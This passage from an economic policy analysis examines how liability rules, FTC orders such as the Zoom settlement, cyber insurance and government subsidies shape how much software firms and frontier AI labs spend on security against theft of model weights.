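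Suppose a payroll firm has a security flaw that creates a 10 percent chance of an attack. The attack would cost its customers $50 million, or $10 million if they had taken precautions, so a warning reduces their expected loss by $4 million (10 percent of $40 million). The precautions cost them $1 million, which makes the warning worth $3 million to them. But a firm liable for all the damage saves $4 million by giving the warning, so it will spend up to $1 million too much on finding the flaw. If it were liable for only 75 percent of the damage, it would save $3 million, which equals the warning's value to customers.

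In this simplified version of the model, the right share is

*firm's share of the damage = 1 − (cost of precautions ÷ expected damage they prevent)*

The lower share would give the firm less reason to prevent attacks, so Lam combines partial liability with a minimum standard for prevention. Full liability would work on its own if the firm also paid for its customers' precautions, but Lam notes that courts rarely award such costs, partly because the hours people spend on patching are hard to measure.

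The model also helps explain security debt. A vendor that expects to find and fix flaws after release gains less from preventing them, so it is more likely to ship a less secure product.

The case for partial liability mostly doesn't apply to stolen weights, because a lab can't patch a thief's copy and few of the people at risk could do much even if the lab warned them. When potential victims have no precautions to pay for, the formula puts the lab's share at 100 percent. Software companies are a partial exception, since they might fix flaws sooner if they were warned that criminals had a powerful model.

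Lam's model assumes that courts can observe a firm's spending and that a regulator knows the right standard. It leaves out attackers who choose their targets and, for simplicity, prices and competition, which matter a great deal to a firm deciding whether to ship early.

### Zoom's order without a fine

The Federal Trade Commission's settlement with the video-call company Zoom shows that an order may cost a firm little once it has grown. The FTC alleged that since at least 2016 Zoom had told users their calls were end-to-end encrypted, which would have kept even Zoom from listening, while it kept keys that could have given it access. In November 2020 Zoom agreed to set up a security program and accept independent assessments every two years, but it paid no fine. The commissioners approved the settlement by three votes to two.

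Rohit Chopra, one of the two commissioners who voted against the FTC's settlement with Zoom, objected that it took no money from the company and gave nothing to the users and small businesses that had relied on its claims. He asked whether Zoom and other large technology companies had grown through deception. Zoom's revenue rose from $623 million in the year ending January 2020 to $2.65 billion the following year, mainly because the pandemic moved meetings online. If Zoom's claims about encryption accounted for only 1 percent of that growth, they brought in about $20 million that year.

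The order made deferring security riskier for Zoom after 2020, because the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind but can seek penalties if the company breaks an order. However, a firm that is still small can foresee that it may not have to build a proper security program until it has won its market, when it would probably want one anyway to satisfy its large customers.

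Private lawsuits cost Zoom more. In 2021 it agreed to pay $85 million to settle claims over privacy and strangers disrupting meetings. That was about 3 percent of its revenue in the year after the pandemic began.

### Losses larger than the firm

A court can't collect more in damages than a firm owns. The economist Steven Shavell argued in 1984 that firms take too little care, even when the law makes them fully liable, if they could go bankrupt or their victims might never sue.

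The earlier formula for a lab's security spending can show the size of the effect. The table assumes that a lab must pay for all the damage from a theft, up to the lab's entire value.

| Social loss from a theft | Spending by a lab worth $10bn | Spending by a lab worth $100bn | Spending by a lab worth $2tn | Best for society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40bn | $0.4bn | $0.9bn | $0.9bn | $0.9bn |
| $400bn | $0.4bn | $1.5bn | $3.1bn | $3.1bn |
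| $4tn | $0.4bn | $1.5bn | $7.0bn | $9.9bn |

The smallest lab spends the same amount in every row, because it can't lose more than $10 billion however much harm the theft does. A lab as valuable as Anthropic after its share offering could pay for the harm from all but the worst thefts in the table. Liability therefore does more to restrain the richest labs than the usual argument about bankruptcy suggests, but it would do less to restrain a small lab with an equally dangerous model.

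Victims would also have trouble proving their case. Someone who lost money to a hacker would have to show that the hacker used a particular stolen model and that the lab's carelessness allowed the theft. If victims could prove this after only one theft in ten, a lab facing the $40 billion loss would expect to bear about $5.4 billion, including the $1.6 billion it loses directly. It would then spend about $270 million on security instead of $900 million. A court could make up for the unproven cases by multiplying the damages in proven ones by ten, but most labs could not pay the resulting $384 billion.

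### What an insurer can and cannot change

A law could require labs to carry enough insurance to pay for the harm they might cause. Insurance could also improve security if insurers charged careless firms more, as car insurers do with reckless drivers.

An insurer has to overcome two problems. Adverse selection arises when the insurer can't tell risky firms from safe ones, so it charges both the same and the safe firms stop buying. Moral hazard arises when a firm becomes careless because the insurer will pay for a breach.

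Suppose a firm has a 10 percent yearly chance of a breach that would cost it $10 million. A control costing $300,000 a year would halve that chance and save $500,000 a year in expected losses, so an uninsured firm would buy it. If the firm has full insurance at a fixed premium, the insurer gets the whole saving and the firm has no reason to buy the control. With partial insurance at a fixed premium, the firm would buy it only if the policy covered less than 40 percent of the loss, because its own share of the saving would then exceed $300,000. A fully insured firm would also buy the control if the insurer checked for it and lowered the premium by more than $300,000 a year in return.

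*Cyber-Insurance in Internet Security* (Pal, 2012) models a market with a single insurer, such as a government agency. The best contracts in the model likewise leave part of the loss with the customer, who then invests more in security. The market works only if everyone must buy a policy.

Only 33 percent of the US insurers in one analysis considered a customer's security when setting prices, according to a finding cited in *Monte Carlo methods to investigate how aggregated cyber insurance claims data impacts* by Woods and Simpson. That figure is several years old, and insurers have since become stricter about basic measures such as a second login step.

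Insurers could also help by sharing what they learn from many firms' claims. Woods and Simpson extended Böhme and Moore's weakest-link model to several firms with the same insurer. When an attacker uses a route that one firm left open, the insurer can tell the others to close it before they suffer the same attack. In their simulations, this sharing could raise the net revenue of all the firms, especially when they knew little about the attackers. But it worked only if the firms had different defenses, because firms that all leave the same route open suffer the attack together and can't learn from each other.

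Insurance also becomes more expensive when many of the insured firms run the same software. Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 1 percent yearly chance of making a $1 million claim. If the breaches are independent, the insurer expects to pay $10 million a year and will very rarely pay more than $20 million. If all the firms run the same program and one flaw would expose them all, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. The average is still $10 million a year, but the insurer must be able to find $1 billion in a single year, so it will charge more or limit its cover.

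Frontier AI labs are an extreme case for insurers. There are only a few of them, they depend on similar chips, and insurers have no confirmed theft of model weights on which to base prices. Woods and Simpson cite a forecast that the global cyber insurance market would reach $14 billion by 2022. At that size, a $40 billion claim would have equaled almost three years of premiums across the whole market.

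Many policies also exclude attacks by states. After the NotPetya attack of 2017, which the US government blamed on Russia's military, insurers refused to pay a claim of about $1.4 billion from the drug company Merck, citing their policies' exclusion of acts of war. A New Jersey appeals court sided with Merck in 2023. That year Lloyd's of London, a large insurance market, began requiring its members' standalone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's security or its ability to function. A lab and its insurer could argue for years over whether a quiet theft of model weights met that standard, and over which state was responsible.

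An insurer pays only for losses that its customer suffers or is legally liable for. If no court would make a lab pay for the harm a stolen model does to strangers, the lab's insurer has no reason to demand better protection against that harm. Compulsory insurance therefore could not replace a liability law, though it could strengthen one by guaranteeing that money is available to pay claims.

### Who should pay for a public benefit

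In the earlier example, raising a lab's security spending from $100 million to $900 million made society $3.2 billion better off but left the lab $640 million worse off. Most of the benefit would go to people who never bought anything from the lab, much as an army protects everyone in a country. Taxpayers could pay the lab $640 million to spend the larger amount and still be far better off.

A subsidy for each dollar of security spending would cost the government more than a single payment for reaching the target. When the lab spends $900 million on security, the last dollar saves it only four cents, so the government would have to pay the other 96. Even if the subsidy covered only the spending above $100 million, it would total $768 million. The single payment would work only if someone could verify that the lab had reached the target.

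One objection is that such payments reward companies as rich as Anthropic for work they already owe the public. A legal minimum could produce the same security, with their shareholders paying the $640 million. Taxpayers don't usually pay a factory to stop polluting a river, and a lab likewise creates the danger by training the model.

Subsidies can also encourage firms to wait. Suppose a $300 million project would reduce a lab's expected loss by $100 million in the first year. If the lab thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that the government will pay for the whole project next year, waiting has the lower expected cost.

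In 2012 a congressional committee warned that equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE threatened American networks. Telephone carriers, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying it because it was cheap and worked well. Removing it later cost taxpayers billions of dollars, according to a House Homeland Security Committee (2026) report on Chinese AI models. Those carriers had much less money than a frontier lab, but their case shows that a firm can sometimes leave its remediation cost to the public.

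The objection is weaker for shared research. Suppose a $300 million program to design a more secure chip would save each of five labs $100 million. No lab would pay for it alone, although together they would save $500 million. The labs could share the cost, but each would prefer to let the others pay. A government that funds the program is not paying for work that any one lab had put off, and it could recover some of the money by charging labs to use the design.

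Threat intelligence has an even stronger claim to public support, because only governments can collect much of it. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, urges US intelligence agencies to look for foreign operations against AI developers and share what they find through both classified and unclassified channels. It also proposes a lead federal agency for the sector and an industry center where labs could exchange warnings. Its main concern is models that labs use internally but have not released, and it warns that Chinese hackers could end up knowing more about these models than American officials do.

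Such warnings would reduce the option value of waiting, because a lab that has seen evidence of an attempt has less left to learn. Sharing the information costs the government little, though a lab needs staff with security clearances to receive the most sensitive part. A warning can't help a lab that already knows about the threat but considers its release date more important.

The federal government can require better security in return for the money it spends on contracts. The Pentagon already requires many contractors that handle sensitive information to meet 110 security requirements. It could also require AI labs that sell to it to protect their model weights to a given level.

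In the example of two competing labs, a contract would have to earn a lab more than $800 million in profit to persuade it not to defer its security work, because doing the work meant giving up that much, whichever choice its rival made. A contract worth a few hundred million dollars a year would therefore give a lab as large as Anthropic little reason to delay a model. It might be enough for work that doesn't affect release dates, such as checking vendors' software. The contract would also have to explicitly require the lab to protect its model weights, since ordinary contract rules protect the government's own information and a lab could satisfy them while leaving its models poorly guarded.
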